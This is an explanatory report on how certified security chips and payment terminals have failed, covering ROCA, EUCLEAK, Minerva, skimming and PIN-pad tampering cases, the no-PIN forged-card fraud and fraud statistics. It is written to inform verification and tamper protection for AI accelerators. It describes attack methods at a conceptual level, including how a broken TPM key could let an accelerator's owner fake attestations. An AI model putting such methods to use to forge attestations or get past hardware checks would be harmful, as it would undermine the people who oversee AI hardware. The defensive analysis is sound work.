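Estonia learned of the flaw only in early September 2017, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with their cards. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) reconstructed why the warning came so late. An Austrian incident report had gone to all EU members in June but named only two products, both from a company that built on Infineon's chips. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library. Following the references between certificates from the named products would not have led to the Estonian card, so finding it would have required a search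 for the library.

According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and gave their holders new certificates. Officials said they had no evidence of identity theft.

### EUCLEAK: a leak during signing

Using elliptic-curve cryptography instead of RSA avoided ROCA, but seven years later the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on Infineon's code for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm. The attack extracts the private key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites.

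Each ECDSA signature depends on a fresh random number, *k*, that must stay secret. One part of the signature is

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* represents the message, *r* is the other part of the signature, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate *d*.

To sign, the chip has to compute *k*⁻¹, the inverse of *k*. Infineon's code did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, and the time its steps took depended on the secret value. NinjaLab measured these timing differences with an electromagnetic probe close to the chip and used them to recover *k*. It first studied a programmable smartcard with a similar chip, because it had more control over that card than over a YubiKey.

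The equipment cost roughly €10,000. An attacker needs the login device for only a few minutes to take the measurements and can do the calculations later. But he also has to open the case, and returning the device without the owner noticing might be harder than taking the measurements.

NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. This is more troubling than ROCA in one respect, because laboratories specifically look for side channels. The flaw also affected other Infineon products, including newer TPMs.

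Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that Infineon quickly patched the flaw and that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe. Owners of older YubiKeys can't install the new firmware, so they have to buy another device to get rid of the flaw. Kondziela also says that the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack on request in late 2024. This shows that a second team of specialists could repeat the attack, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary thief could.

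### Whether bank cards were at risk

ROCA came closest to affecting payment cards. Nemec and colleagues note that EMVCo had approved Infineon's library for bank cards, and they cite certificates for two chips, the M7892 from 2012 and the M7893 from 2013. They examined 13 bank cards from four European countries. Six contained Infineon chips, but none of the 13 had a weak key. The card makers had presumably generated the keys another way, perhaps on their own equipment.

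Thirteen cards are a very small sample. Even if a third of all bank cards with Infineon chips had weak keys, a random sample of six would contain no weak keys about 9% of the time. Nemec and colleagues knew of no public collection of bank-card keys that would allow a better check.

Bank cards tend to use short keys to keep payments fast, so weak ones could have been cheap to break. Five of the 13 cards had 1,024-bit keys, which would have cost at most $76 each to break. The other eight had keys of 768, 896 or 960 bits, lengths outside the ranges that CRoCS listed as practical to break with this attack.

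A thief who broke a card's RSA key could make a copy that passed a terminal's check for a genuine card. But the thief still wouldn't have the separate secret that the chip uses to compute the code it sends to the issuer, so the copy would be useful mainly where a terminal approved a payment without contacting the issuer.

EUCLEAK is even further from a demonstrated payment attack. NinjaLab's targets included chips with the same names as the two EMVCo had approved, so the hardware designs probably overlapped, but the versions and the software may have differed. An EMVCo certificate for the chip also does not show that a bank card ever ran the faulty code. Bank cards have mostly used RSA, not ECDSA, to prove that they are genuine.

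In neither case were bank-card keys stolen, and none of these researchers describes anyone extracting such keys in large numbers. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because they weren't investigating fraud. Large-scale extraction is also unlikely for economic reasons, since a physical attack on a card normally gives access to only one account.

### One chip or every chip

The three attacks differ in how much work remains after somebody has discovered the method.

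| Attack | Work needed for each further key | Products exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky | Obtain the chip, open it and read its circuits | Infineon chips of the same design |
| EUCLEAK | Hold the device for a few minutes, then analyse the measurements | Devices that run the faulty ECDSA code |
| ROCA | Obtain the public key and pay for computing time | Devices that generated RSA keys with the faulty library |

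EUCLEAK and ROCA both came from flaws in shared software, but only ROCA can be exploited without physical access to the chip. Because the attacker needs only a public key, tamper sensors, shields and a locked building do not protect against ROCA.

Even ROCA was expensive to use on a large scale. At Amazon's prices and the average amount of work, breaking all 71,417 weak Estonian keys in the sample would have cost about $1.4 billion, so an attacker would have had to choose valuable targets. For an attacker who already owned the computers and paid only for electricity, Nemec and colleagues estimated a worst-case cost of $944 per 2,048-bit key. The average cost would be half that, or about $34 million for the same keys. The owner of a large data centre with suitable processors to spare would pay closer to the lower figure.

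The TPM results show how the owner of an AI accelerator with a weak key could send false reports about where the chip was or what it was running, without opening it. A TPM contains a permanent key from the manufacturer, which other computers use to recognise a genuine chip. An attacker who breaks this key can create a new key outside the chip, sign it with the broken one and have other computers trust it. By breaking the key that signs attestations, the attacker can also hide changes to the machine's software.

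Nemec and colleagues suggest using two or more independent implementations to generate a key, so that a mistake in one doesn't expose the key. This would require changes to existing systems, but a new type of accelerator could include it from the start. The implementations would have to use different libraries, since two chips that contain the same one would add little protection.

### When certified parts are combined badly

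A certified library can also become unsafe when another company uses it incorrectly. In 2019 researchers published Minerva, a timing attack on several products, including the Athena IDProtect smartcard. The card was certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, and its cryptographic functions came from a toolbox by the chip maker Atmel, which had its own Common Criteria certificate.

The toolbox offered a secure set of elliptic-curve functions and a fast set. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the fast set was documented as having no protection against power analysis. The card's software probably called the fast functions by mistake, which composite evaluation should have caught. Janovsky and colleagues found 32 more certificates that refer directly to the vulnerable toolbox, and the products they cover might have the same problem.

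Before extracting a key from Google's Titan login device, researchers used public Common Criteria reports to find smartcards with similar NXP chips. They practised on one of these cards, which was easier to control than the Titan. Anyone who wanted to warn other customers about the flaw would have needed the same reports, so keeping them secret would have slowed defenders as well as attackers. A determined attacker can often find a similar product without the reports by buying several and comparing them.

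### Counting flaws in certified products

Individual attacks don't show what share of certified products is vulnerable, so Janovsky and colleagues automatically matched Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. Of 5,356 current and archived certificates, 362 (about 7%) had at least one recorded vulnerability. The study covers operating systems, network equipment and other products as well as chips.

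The matching found only 23 vulnerable smartcard certificates, 16 affected by ROCA and seven by the Titan flaw. These figures are a lower limit, because smartcard makers don't treat the database as the main place to report flaws. Another 119 certificates referred to those affected by ROCA. Some of the products they cover probably contained the faulty library, but a reference alone doesn't prove it.

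The researchers also compared products' vulnerabilities with their certification levels. Products with higher levels tended to have less severe flaws, with a correlation of −0.28, but the number of flaws hardly changed. The researchers left smartcards out of this comparison because there were so few records for them, so it can't show whether stricter evaluation makes a card chip safer. The study also did not include EMVCo's certificates.

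A better count would require manufacturers and certifiers to disclose more. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that certifiers publish why they decided that a known flaw doesn't affect a certified product, and explain why a certificate ended early. They also want laboratories to automate some tests and publish the results, so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

*SoK* (2026), a review that draws on its author's experience in an accredited American laboratory, sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes by the stage at which they occur. It lists ROCA and Minerva among the critical flaws that researchers have found in products certified at high levels. This classification could help the designers of a new scheme for AI accelerators decide where to add checks, but it doesn't measure how often each kind of failure happens.

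## Criminal attacks on terminals and cards

Most gangs that stole from card accounts wanted a PIN and the data from the magnetic stripe, which together let them withdraw cash with a copied card. They could collect both without learning any cryptographic keys, so criminals have rarely needed the microscopes or mathematics that researchers used against security chips.

The known cases differ in how well they test tamper protection. Some criminals may have opened a working terminal without setting off its sensors. Others bypassed the sensors by working outside the protected area, or used a method that did not test the sensors. Published accounts often lack the detail to tell which happened.

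### Shell's fuel stations, 2006

In May 2006 Shell stopped taking chip-and-PIN payments at 600 British fuel stations after thieves took more than £1 million from customers' accounts. BBC News' *Petrol firm suspends chip-and-pin* (2006) reported eight arrests. Shell went back to signatures at the stations it owned, while about 400 franchised stations kept chip and PIN, according to The Register (2006).

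The known tampering affected far fewer stations than the shutdown. Finextra's *UK banks rocked by £1 million Chip & PIN card cloning fraud* reports altered card readers at just three stations. The thieves recorded magnetic-stripe data and PINs, then used cloned cards abroad. NS Energy reported that the fraud came to light when customers found money missing, and that police suspected criminals posing as engineers had tampered with the terminals. It is unclear how long the terminals had been collecting data.

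APACS, the banks' trade association, said the PIN pads were supposed to shut down and that this had "obviously failed". Shell replied that its system was fully accredited. *Shell Suspends Chip & Pin in the UK* (Schneier on Security, 2006) quotes both statements. Both could be true, since an accredited terminal can still fail.

But the failure was less obvious than APACS suggested. The terminals ran Linux and accepted remote management. *The mythical tamper-proof PIN pad?*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, raised the possibility that an attacker had replaced their software without opening them, which could have affected every terminal at once. The post considered an external skimmer unlikely, because the curved card slot made it hard to attach one without customers noticing. Attackers would have had to defeat the tamper sensors to put a hidden device inside the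 case, but a software attack would have bypassed them. The public evidence does not show which of these two methods was used.

Thieves also had an easier method, which tamper sensors do not prevent. Some terminals sent card data to the bank unencrypted, so a dishonest employee could copy it from the shop's network, then get the PIN by watching the customer type it. Drimer and colleagues thought this attack had been widely used at fuel stations, where criminals had also used security cameras to capture PINs.

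### Swapped and bugged PIN pads in American shops

In early May 2011 banks and police contacted Michaels, an American chain of craft shops, about fraudulent debit card transactions. The company's first announcement, reproduced in *Michaels Alerts Customers of Potential Debit and Credit Card Fraud* (Dissent, 2011), mentioned only shops around Chicago. After checking its 964 American shops, Michaels (2011) reported signs of tampering on fewer than 90 PIN pads, about 1% of the total, and removed some 7,200 others as a precaution. The next day, Michaels (2011) said the exposure had lasted from 8 February to 6 May, which means the altered pads had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

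Estimates of the damage differ widely. Security Magazine reported that the tampering had reached 20 states but that Michaels knew of fewer than 100 debit cards used fraudulently. A source quoted by Krebs on Security (2011) said there were thousands of victims and millions of dollars in losses. Michaels may have counted only the cases reported to it by then.

Michaels said it did not know exactly how the tampering had happened, and it gave several pads to the US Secret Service. According to The Green Sheet's *Michaels breach reveals gray areas* (2011), criminals had swapped the shops' certified pads for ones that copied card data. Thieves had done something similar at the grocery chain Aldi in 11 states between June and August 2010. A consultant on that case told Krebs that the criminals distracted shop staff long enough to replace a PIN pad.

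Swapping out a shop's PIN pad doesn't require defeating the sensors inside it. But the replacement has to keep taking payments, or the staff will notice, and it needs a key that the bank recognises to encrypt PINs. The gang had therefore probably altered genuine pads without erasing their keys, either by defeating the sensors or by adding the bug outside the protected area. It could have done this in private and practised on as many pads as it could buy or steal.

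The pads may also have had weak protection. The Green Sheet calls them certified under the Payment Application Data Security Standard, but that standard covered payment software, not physical security. American Banker's *Michaels PIN-Pad Breach Raises Questions About Common Data-Security Practices* adds that Michaels was partway through replacing its terminals with tamper-resistant models when the fraud surfaced. The case is therefore poor evidence about terminals that had passed the strictest tests of the time.

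The bookseller Barnes & Noble had a similar problem in 2012. Criminals had put bugs that recorded card numbers and PINs in one PIN pad at each of 63 shops, less than 1% of the chain's pads, according to Associated Press' *B&N* (2012). The shops were in nine states, from California to Rhode Island. On 14 September, the company disconnected the pads in all of its roughly 700 shops. Customers paying by credit card then had to do so directly at the cash register, according to Engadget's *Over 60 Barnes & Noble locations victims of PIN pad tampering* (2012).

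Barnes & Noble told the public more than five weeks later. The law firm Mintz (2012) noted that the announcement did not explain how the company had discovered the bugs. The fraud's start date, and therefore its duration, is also unknown. The bugs evidently did not disable the pads, but it is not known whether the criminals defeated the sensors or avoided them.

### Tampering before delivery

Criminals who bug terminals before delivery do not have to visit each shop. In October 2008 newspapers reported that bugged terminals had reached shops in several European countries, and that criminals had probably tampered with them at a factory in China or soon after they left it. The reports relied heavily on an American counterintelligence official and unnamed people familiar with the investigation, so they are reasonable evidence that investigators had found bugged terminals but weak evidence of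 where the tampering took place. There seems to be no public forensic report showing what happened to the tamper sensors.

Where a terminal was bugged matters for judging the tamper response. Somebody who plants a bug on the production line before the sensors are active doesn't have to get past them, but somebody who intercepts a finished terminal on its way to the shop may have to.

Europol's *Crime Areas* says that criminals traditionally obtained a terminal to study its defences, and that altering a shop's terminal and returning it remained effective. It also mentions dishonest merchants and network intrusions, in which malicious software copies card data from the terminal's memory while the data is unencrypted. Such intrusions bypass the terminal's physical sensors. As of 2014, Europol's description did not include supply-chain tampering.

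The Barnes & Noble case also raised suspicions that the pads had been tampered with in the supply chain. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Damballa told Dark Reading that this was unlikely because each affected shop had only one altered pad. A compromised batch from a factory or warehouse would probably have left some shops with several. Other observers suspected an inside job, partly because criminals often have to return to a bugged pad to collect its data.

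### Devices over or inside the card slot

Criminals don't have to open a terminal if they can put their own device between it and the card. An overlay fits on the outside of the terminal and can copy the card's magnetic stripe or record key presses. A shim, the thin circuit that the Cambridge researchers proposed in 2008, sits inside the slot and reads the data passing between the chip and the terminal. Light Blue Touchpaper (2006) had warned a month after the Shell fraud that criminals could hide a miniature interceptor in the slot.

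Overlays are so cheap that, according to Europol, the money from a single copied card could pay for a complete skimming kit. Criminals ordered many of the parts from China and assembled them in the EU, particularly in Bulgaria and Romania. Skimming gangs often worked in one country for only a few days before moving on, so an inspection a week later might find nothing.

An attack on car park payment terminals in France went further than copying a card's magnetic stripe. The Connexion's *New kind of bank card fraud hits car park payments in France* describes how a technician at a hospital in Créteil, near Paris, noticed a small box on a payment terminal. Security cameras and surveillance showed one man guarding the terminal while another stood at a cash machine a few kilometres away. The second man withdrew money with a counterfeit card just as the victim typed the PIN, taking €400 on average.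 The gang stayed in a neighbourhood for only a few hours. Police called it the first fraud of this type detected in France.

The timing suggests a relay attack, in which the box passes messages between the victim's card and a terminal or cash machine elsewhere. If so, the victim's own chip approved the withdrawal, and the thieves did not need to copy its keys. The box was on the outside of the terminal, so the attack bypassed any tamper sensors inside. Measuring how quickly the card replies would be a better defence, because a relay over several kilometres adds a delay.

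### The no-PIN attack

The best-documented criminal case exploited a flaw in how the card and terminal communicated. In a British chip payment, the terminal sent the PIN to the card, and the card sent back a response indicating whether it was correct. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed that the terminal could not verify that this response came from the card.

The researchers put a device between a card and a terminal. It passed on every message until the terminal sent the PIN. The device blocked that message and signaled to the terminal that the PIN was correct, so a thief with a stolen card could type any number. Since the card had received no PIN, it processed the payment as one approved by signature, or without any customer check, and produced a valid code for the bank.

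The terminal's and the card's records of the payment contradicted each other, but nobody noticed. The terminal's record mainly listed failures, and the terminal had detected none. The card's record often showed whether the card had checked a PIN, but in a format that only the bank could read. British terminals were supposed to send the bank enough information to compare the two records, but the experiment showed that the banks weren't using it to stop such payments.

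The attack used a laptop, a $189 circuit board, an $8 card reader, a $2 interface chip and a fake card with wires attached. It worked on live terminals at three sites, but not at cash machines, where the bank checks the PIN itself. A thief could use a stolen card only until the bank blocked it.

The researchers warned the banks in early December 2009 and published two months later. The UK Cards Association, a trade body, responded that the method "will never present a real threat to our customers' cards" (quoted in *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?*, Bentham's Gaze, 2015). SecureIDNews (2010) listed similar objections, including the technical skill required and the risk that a shop assistant would notice wires running up the thief's sleeve. Murdoch and colleagues thought criminals could easily shrink the equipment, and described a version that would fit inside a single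 card, with a chip cut from the stolen card.

Criminals built something very similar within about a year. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) examines one of about 40 forged cards that appeared in 2011. The forger had cut the chip from a stolen card, wired it to a second, programmable chip that intercepted the PIN check, and put both in the plastic body of another stolen card.

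In a presentation of the case, Ferradi puts the loss at less than €600,000 over 7,000 transactions, or at most about €86 per transaction and €15,000 per card. The gang used the cards to buy goods in Belgium and then resold the goods.

The court-ordered examination took three months of full-time work. The investigators began with methods that would not destroy the evidence:

1. They looked at the card and found that heat had deformed the plastic around the chip. The visible chip was marked "FUN", the name of a programmable card used by hobbyists.
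2. They monitored the card's messages to a terminal. The chip gave a different name and account number from those on the plastic.
3. They took X-rays, which showed a second chip and extra wires that an ordinary FUN card does not have.
4. They measured the card's power use. The programmable chip passed ordinary commands to the stolen chip but answered the PIN command by itself.

The fourth step was a side-channel measurement, the same technique that attackers use to extract keys. It helped because the forger had locked the programmable chip, so the investigators could not read its software. They asked the judge for permission to take the card apart only after these tests, and the disassembly confirmed how it worked.

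The stolen chip's secrets stayed intact. The gang did not need to extract a key, because the chip still authenticated itself and calculated the bank's codes as designed. The attack also did not test the terminals' tamper response, because the thieves inserted the forged cards in the normal way. The cards were 0.4 to 0.7 millimetres too thick but still fitted the readers.

### How the no-PIN fraud ended

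In May 2011 the French banks' card group noticed that about a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier were being used in Belgium, so the fraud had probably run for weeks or months before anyone recognised the pattern. Police compared the times and places of the payments with the identities of nearby mobile phones. According to SecurityWeek's *Fraudsters Stole $680,000 Via MitM Attack on EMV Cards*, this led them to a 25-year-old woman and later to the rest of the gang, including the engineer who had made the cards.

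The gang made the search easier by returning to the same few places, as Help Net Security's *Criminals hacked chip-and-PIN system by perfecting researchers' PoC attack* explains. Police arrested five people in 2011 and 2012, according to Finextra.

The arrests stopped this gang, but the banks also had to stop others from copying its method. Softpedia's *X-Ray scans were needed to detect the forged credit cards* quotes the forensic researchers as saying a new authentication mode and checks in the payment network had made the attack unusable. SecurityWeek identifies the mode as Combined Data Authentication (CDA), in which the card also signs the transaction.

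Murdoch and colleagues had argued, however, that CDA alone would not help, because the attack doesn't change the transaction data that the card signs and the signature would still be valid. But CDA can help if the terminal also reads the card's record of whether it checked a PIN. The signature prevents the device in the middle from altering that record in an offline payment. The fix that worked was probably a combination of signatures and comparisons, and it did not require a stronger chip or a better tamper mesh.

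### What merchants must do

Most attacks on terminals require access to a shop, so the card industry makes merchants partly responsible for protecting their terminals. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle card data, and its ninth requirement covers physical access. Version 3.0, published in November 2013 after the Michaels and Barnes & Noble cases, was the first to include specific duties for terminals.

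| Merchant's duty | Attack it could catch | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a list of terminals with their models, locations and serial numbers | A swap like those at Aldi | Misses a bug in the shop's own terminal |
| Inspect terminals regularly for tampering or substitution | An overlay or a damaged case | May miss a shim or a carefully hidden bug |
| Check the identity of repair staff before giving them access | False engineers, as police suspected at Shell | Depends on staff challenging a convincing visitor |
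| Train staff to notice and report suspicious behaviour | A gang that distracts the cashier | Helps less at unattended machines |

The merchant decides how often to inspect the terminals, based on its own assessment of the risk. The card networks and the merchant's bank decide whether the merchant has to prove that it complies. Many small shops do this by filling in a questionnaire themselves.

These rules assume that the merchant is honest but may be careless. A merchant who works with the thieves can write the altered terminal's serial number on the list and report that it passed every inspection. Drimer and colleagues noted that such a merchant might prefer a shim to other methods because he could deny knowing about it if police found it.

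Some card thefts involve dishonest merchants. Help Net Security's *Card skimming gang stole 3M euros using ghost PoS terminals* describes a French case, which Europol began in late 2013, involving altered terminals in taxis and discount shops. The terminals copied the customer's card, then either produced a fake receipt or reported a connection error, which forced the customer to pay another way. Accomplices used cloned cards to withdraw the money in the Miami area, Dubai and Thailand.

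Key erasure might not have stopped this gang. A terminal doesn't need the bank's keys to fake a payment, so criminals can still use it to deceive customers after its tamper response has erased the keys. The tamper response deters an owner only if he needs the device to do something it can't do without its keys. An AI accelerator that stopped computing when it lost its keys would deter its owner more strongly, but someone other than the owner would still have to inspect it.

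### Attacks that never become cases

In the cases where the means of discovery is known, customers, banks or maintenance workers detected the attack. None of the published accounts mentions a tamper sensor detecting one. This doesn't show that the sensors rarely work, because the attacks they stop may go unrecorded. A gang that triggers a sensor is left with a disabled terminal and no stolen money, and the shop may send the terminal for repair without anyone counting it as an attempted fraud.

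Other attacks succeed without anybody tracing them to a terminal. Banks often find a compromised shop by looking for a place where many defrauded customers used their cards. A gang that copied only a few cards in each shop, or waited months before using the copies, would be much harder to find. A shim could also be gone before anybody searched for it.

Murdoch and colleagues thought the no-PIN attack might also explain some disputes between banks and customers. They regularly heard from people whose cards had been used soon after a theft and who insisted that the thief could not have known the PIN. The researchers could rarely check these cases because banks almost always refused to release the card's record of the PIN check. Banks also commonly kept transaction logs for only 120 days, and after a complaint they typically destroyed the card or asked the customer to do so.

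Even the surviving evidence could mislead. In a 2009 case, the bank and an official adjudicator relied on a receipt marked "Verified by PIN", although the no-PIN attack produces a receipt with the same words. In another case, the shop's receipt included the terminal's technical record. Murdoch and colleagues decoded it and found that the shop had accepted a signature, not a PIN, and the customer got a refund.

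## What fraud statistics show and what the payment network adds

Fraud statistics include losses that never become criminal cases, because banks count a fraudulent payment even if nobody finds the terminal where the thief obtained the card's details. They show that counterfeit-card fraud fell sharply after banks adopted chips, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of tamper sensors, because the industry changed several other protections in the same years.

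### Counterfeit cards in Britain

Most British shops had moved to chip and PIN by early 2006, but counterfeit fraud kept growing for a while. Drimer and colleagues cite losses of £72.3 million for the first half of 2007, up 37% from 2006. Counterfeit fraud had fallen within Britain but had risen by more abroad. A copied magnetic stripe still worked in many other countries, and criminals could get a British cash machine to read the stripe by making the chip appear unreadable.

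UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, gives these later figures for British cards:

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Lost and stolen cards | £96.3m | £77.2m | £109.8m |
| Remote purchases | £432.3m | £412.5m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud | £618.1m | £524.5m | £594.9m |
| Card fraud stopped before any loss | £986.0m | £966.6m | £1,333.3m |

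Counterfeit cards cost about £145 million in 2007, assuming losses in the second half of the year matched those in the first. That is roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. UK Finance attributes the decline to the introduction of chips in Britain and their later spread abroad. Its figures level off after 2021 and rise by 21% in 2025, although it calls the decline since 2008 continuous.

Card-present fraud as a whole did not fall nearly as much. A chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop a thief from using the real one. Losses at British cash machines dropped from £43.1 million in 2016 to £25.7 million in 2025, while losses in shops rose from £62.8 million to £86.3 million. More than half of the 2025 shop losses came from contactless payments, which usually need no PIN.

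### Counterfeit cards in Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB) collects figures for the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which covers the euro area and other countries, including Britain. Its *Report on card fraud* (2012) puts the cost of counterfeit cards at €344 million in 2010. Its *Seventh report on card fraud* shows that counterfeit fraud fell a further 56.8% between 2015 and 2019. In the euro area alone, all types of card fraud totalled €1.03 billion in 2019, or 0.032% of spending.

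The newest figures are in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority and the ECB. In 2024 counterfeit cards accounted for 11% of the fraud in card payments made in person, which works out at about €24 million. This amount leaves out cash withdrawals and British cards, so it can't be compared directly with the €344 million. In the same data, counterfeit cards account for 9% of remote card fraud. Remote purchases don't require a physical card, so banks may not all use the category in the same way.

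### Where the fraud went

At the end of 2007, 81% of the EU's cash machines could read chips, but only 65% of its shop terminals could. Over the next two years, some counterfeit losses shifted from cash machines to shops. The ECB thought this might be because shop terminals were upgraded more slowly, and that some losses may have shifted back to cash machines once the shops caught up in 2010.

Fraud also moved abroad. The share of SEPA's counterfeit losses that occurred outside SEPA rose from 61% in 2010 to 78% in 2011, according to EuropaWire (2013). Figures from ATM Marketplace for the first two years below, and from the ECB for the last, show how the pattern differed between machines:

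| Year | Share of cash-machine counterfeit losses outside SEPA | Share of shop-terminal counterfeit losses outside SEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 53% | 58% |
| 2012 | 94% | 65% |
| 2019 | 87% | 34% |

The United States was an obvious destination for fraud because it adopted chips late. PYMNTS's *Europe's EMV Transition Forces Fraud Abroad* reports that fraud losses at Discover, an American card company, rose by 70% from 2010 to 2012, partly because of tighter controls elsewhere. In October 2015, the large card networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud, which gave most American shops a strong reason to install chip readers. Counterfeit losses on European cards used outside SEPA fell by 77.2% between 2015 and 2019, which the ECB attributes to the worldwide spread of chip technology. The fall is consistent with a large effect from the American change, but the figure covers European cards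 in all countries outside SEPA, not American cards before and after the switch.

The third destination is remote purchases, since criminals can buy online with a stolen card number without copying the card. In SEPA, remote fraud grew from 46% of all card fraud in 2008 to 60% in 2012, according to Finextra's *Internet drives growth in European card fraud*. By 2019 it had reached 80%.

But displaced counterfeiters can hardly account for all of the growth in remote fraud, which rose in SEPA from €648 million in 2010 to €1.50 billion in 2019. That increase is more than twice as large as all counterfeit fraud in 2010. People were also shopping online much more, which gave more opportunities to criminals, including any who had never copied cards.

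### Why tamper sensors can't take all the credit

A counterfeiter has to steal a card's data and then successfully use a copy of the card. Tamper-responsive terminals can prevent some of the thefts, while chips and bank checks make the copies harder to use. Fraud statistics mostly record the use of copies. UK Finance's breakdown by location, for example, shows where criminals used a card, not where they stole its details, so a theft from a bugged terminal in London could appear as a cash withdrawal abroad.

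The timing also suggests that the sensors don't explain most of the fall in fraud. British shops already had tamper-responsive terminals in 2007, when counterfeit fraud was rising. Later terminals may have been better protected, but the fall in losses outside SEPA after 2015 fits the spread of chip readers more closely than any known change in tamper protection.

Fraud rates can mislead too. The consultancy PaySys (2020) criticised the ECB for dividing fraud in each channel by the value of all card payments. Suppose shops lose 0.01% of their card sales to fraud every year, but their share of all card spending falls from 90% to 70% as people shop online. The published rate for shops would fall from 0.009% to 0.007%, even though paying in a shop was no safer. The 2025 European report avoids this problem by dividing fraud in each channel by the value of card payments in that channel. In 2024,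 fraud was 0.091% of the value of remote card payments and 0.007% of the value of in-person ones.

### What changed in the network

The liability shift gave shops a financial reason to install chip readers. Before the shift, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit copy. Under the new rules, if a criminal used a copied stripe from a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the shop's bank bore the loss and could pass it on to the shop. The card networks introduced this rule in Europe about a decade before they did in the United States. The rule spread chip readers quickly, but it also moved losses between companies, so a fall in one bank's losses did not necessarily mean less fraud.

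Online authorisation lets the issuer verify the chip's one-time code, check the account and look for suspicious patterns before approving a payment. The ECB gives the example of a card used in Lisbon and Los Angeles within two hours, which suggests somebody has copied it. The issuer can then block the card.

A network can even make a copied magnetic stripe harder to use. In a system the ECB describes, the central server writes a new random number to the stripe after each domestic transaction and checks it at the start of the next one. If a thief copies the card, both versions initially have the right number. Once either is used, the other is out of date and the server can reject it. If the thief pays first, however, his payment goes through and the customer's card is rejected.

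Blocking also limits how long stolen data stays useful. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit passed about 2.8 million compromised card numbers to card issuers so that the issuers could act before criminals used the numbers. Spending limits cap the loss from each payment. The average fraudulent card payment in the European data for 2024 was €76, compared with €2,155 for a fraudulent bank transfer, and the EBA and ECB suggest that lower limits on cards may be part of the reason.

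Separate keys keep the theft of one terminal's secrets from exposing the others. In a common method called derived unique key per transaction (DUKPT), the bank has a master key *M* and gives terminal *i* a starting key

*K*ᵢ = *f*(*M*, *ID*ᵢ)

where *ID*ᵢ is the terminal's identifier and *f* is a one-way function. For payment number *t*, the terminal uses another key derived from *K*ᵢ and *t*, then erases it. It sends *ID*ᵢ and *t* unencrypted with the payment, so the bank can calculate the same key from *M* without storing a key for every terminal.

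A thief who opens one terminal therefore learns nothing about the keys in the others, and forward secrecy protects that terminal's earlier payments. If the bank discovers the theft, it can reject all messages with that terminal's identifier. The arrangement fails completely if someone steals *M* from the bank's hardware security module.

Key changes and blocking cannot detect a bug that copies PINs while the terminal works normally. The bug doesn't produce an unusual message, so the bank may learn of it only when customers report fraud. Tamper sensors are most useful here because they can stop the theft before it produces anything the network could detect.

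### A comparison that could separate the causes

The ECB found no obvious pattern in fraud levels across countries, although they adopted chips at different speeds. At the end of 2010, all British and French cards had chips, but only 0.05% of Polish ones did. People used their cards far more often in some countries than in others, and criminals may prefer a country where there is more money to steal.

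The same report describes a more informative case, in which one country's national card system had a technical feature that prevented domestic fraud even on magnetic-stripe payments but did not work abroad. The ECB suggests that low domestic fraud in some countries may reflect extra monitoring or security of this kind. Because the same cards were protected at home but not abroad, the contrast is reasonable evidence that a network can suppress counterfeit fraud without a chip. It isn't conclusive, since criminals abroad may also have faced weaker policing or different terminals.

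To measure the effect of tamper protection, a researcher would need shops that differed only in their terminals. A large retail chain could replace an old model with a better-protected one in a randomly chosen half of its shops and keep the same bank, cards and liability rules everywhere. The researcher would then compare how many terminals criminals had compromised in each group. Fraud losses would be a poor measure, because the bank might block the stolen cards before anyone used them.

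Comparing two terminal models this way would take thousands of terminals. At Michaels, the American craft chain, criminals had tampered with about 1% of the PIN pads. If the better model cut that rate to 0.5%, the chain would need about 4,700 terminals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, a trial would need more, because gangs attack several shops in one area and most chains have fewer attacks than Michaels did. Engineers would also have to examine every terminal whose alarm went off, to distinguish attempted attacks from accidents.

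The other changes need separate comparisons. To study the liability shift, a researcher could compare fraud before and after the rule took effect at shops that kept the same equipment. To study online authorisation, it would be best to compare similar payments just above and just below the amount at which a terminal had to contact the bank.

### Taking PINs on ordinary phones

The payment industry has since tested how far a network can replace tamper-responsive hardware. In 2018 the PCI Security Standards Council published Software-based PIN Entry on COTS (SPoC), a standard that lets customers type a PIN on the screen of a shopkeeper's ordinary phone or tablet (COTS means "commercial off-the-shelf"). These devices have no tamper mesh and don't erase their keys when somebody opens the case. A broader standard, Mobile Payments on COTS (MPoC), followed in 2022.

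| | Conventional terminal | SPoC | MPoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the customer types the PIN | The terminal | An ordinary phone or tablet | An ordinary phone or tablet |
| What reads the card | The terminal | A separate certified reader | The phone's contactless antenna or a separate reader |
| How the system detects tampering | Sensors in the terminal | Sensors in the reader; software checks and remote monitoring for the phone | Software checks and remote monitoring, plus sensors in any separate reader |

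SPoC keeps some of the old hardware. The small reader has tamper protection and encrypts the card's account number, so the phone handles the PIN without being able to read that number. The phone encrypts the PIN and sends it to the reader, which prepares it for the bank. An attacker who takes over the phone might capture PINs but would still need the matching cards or their details.

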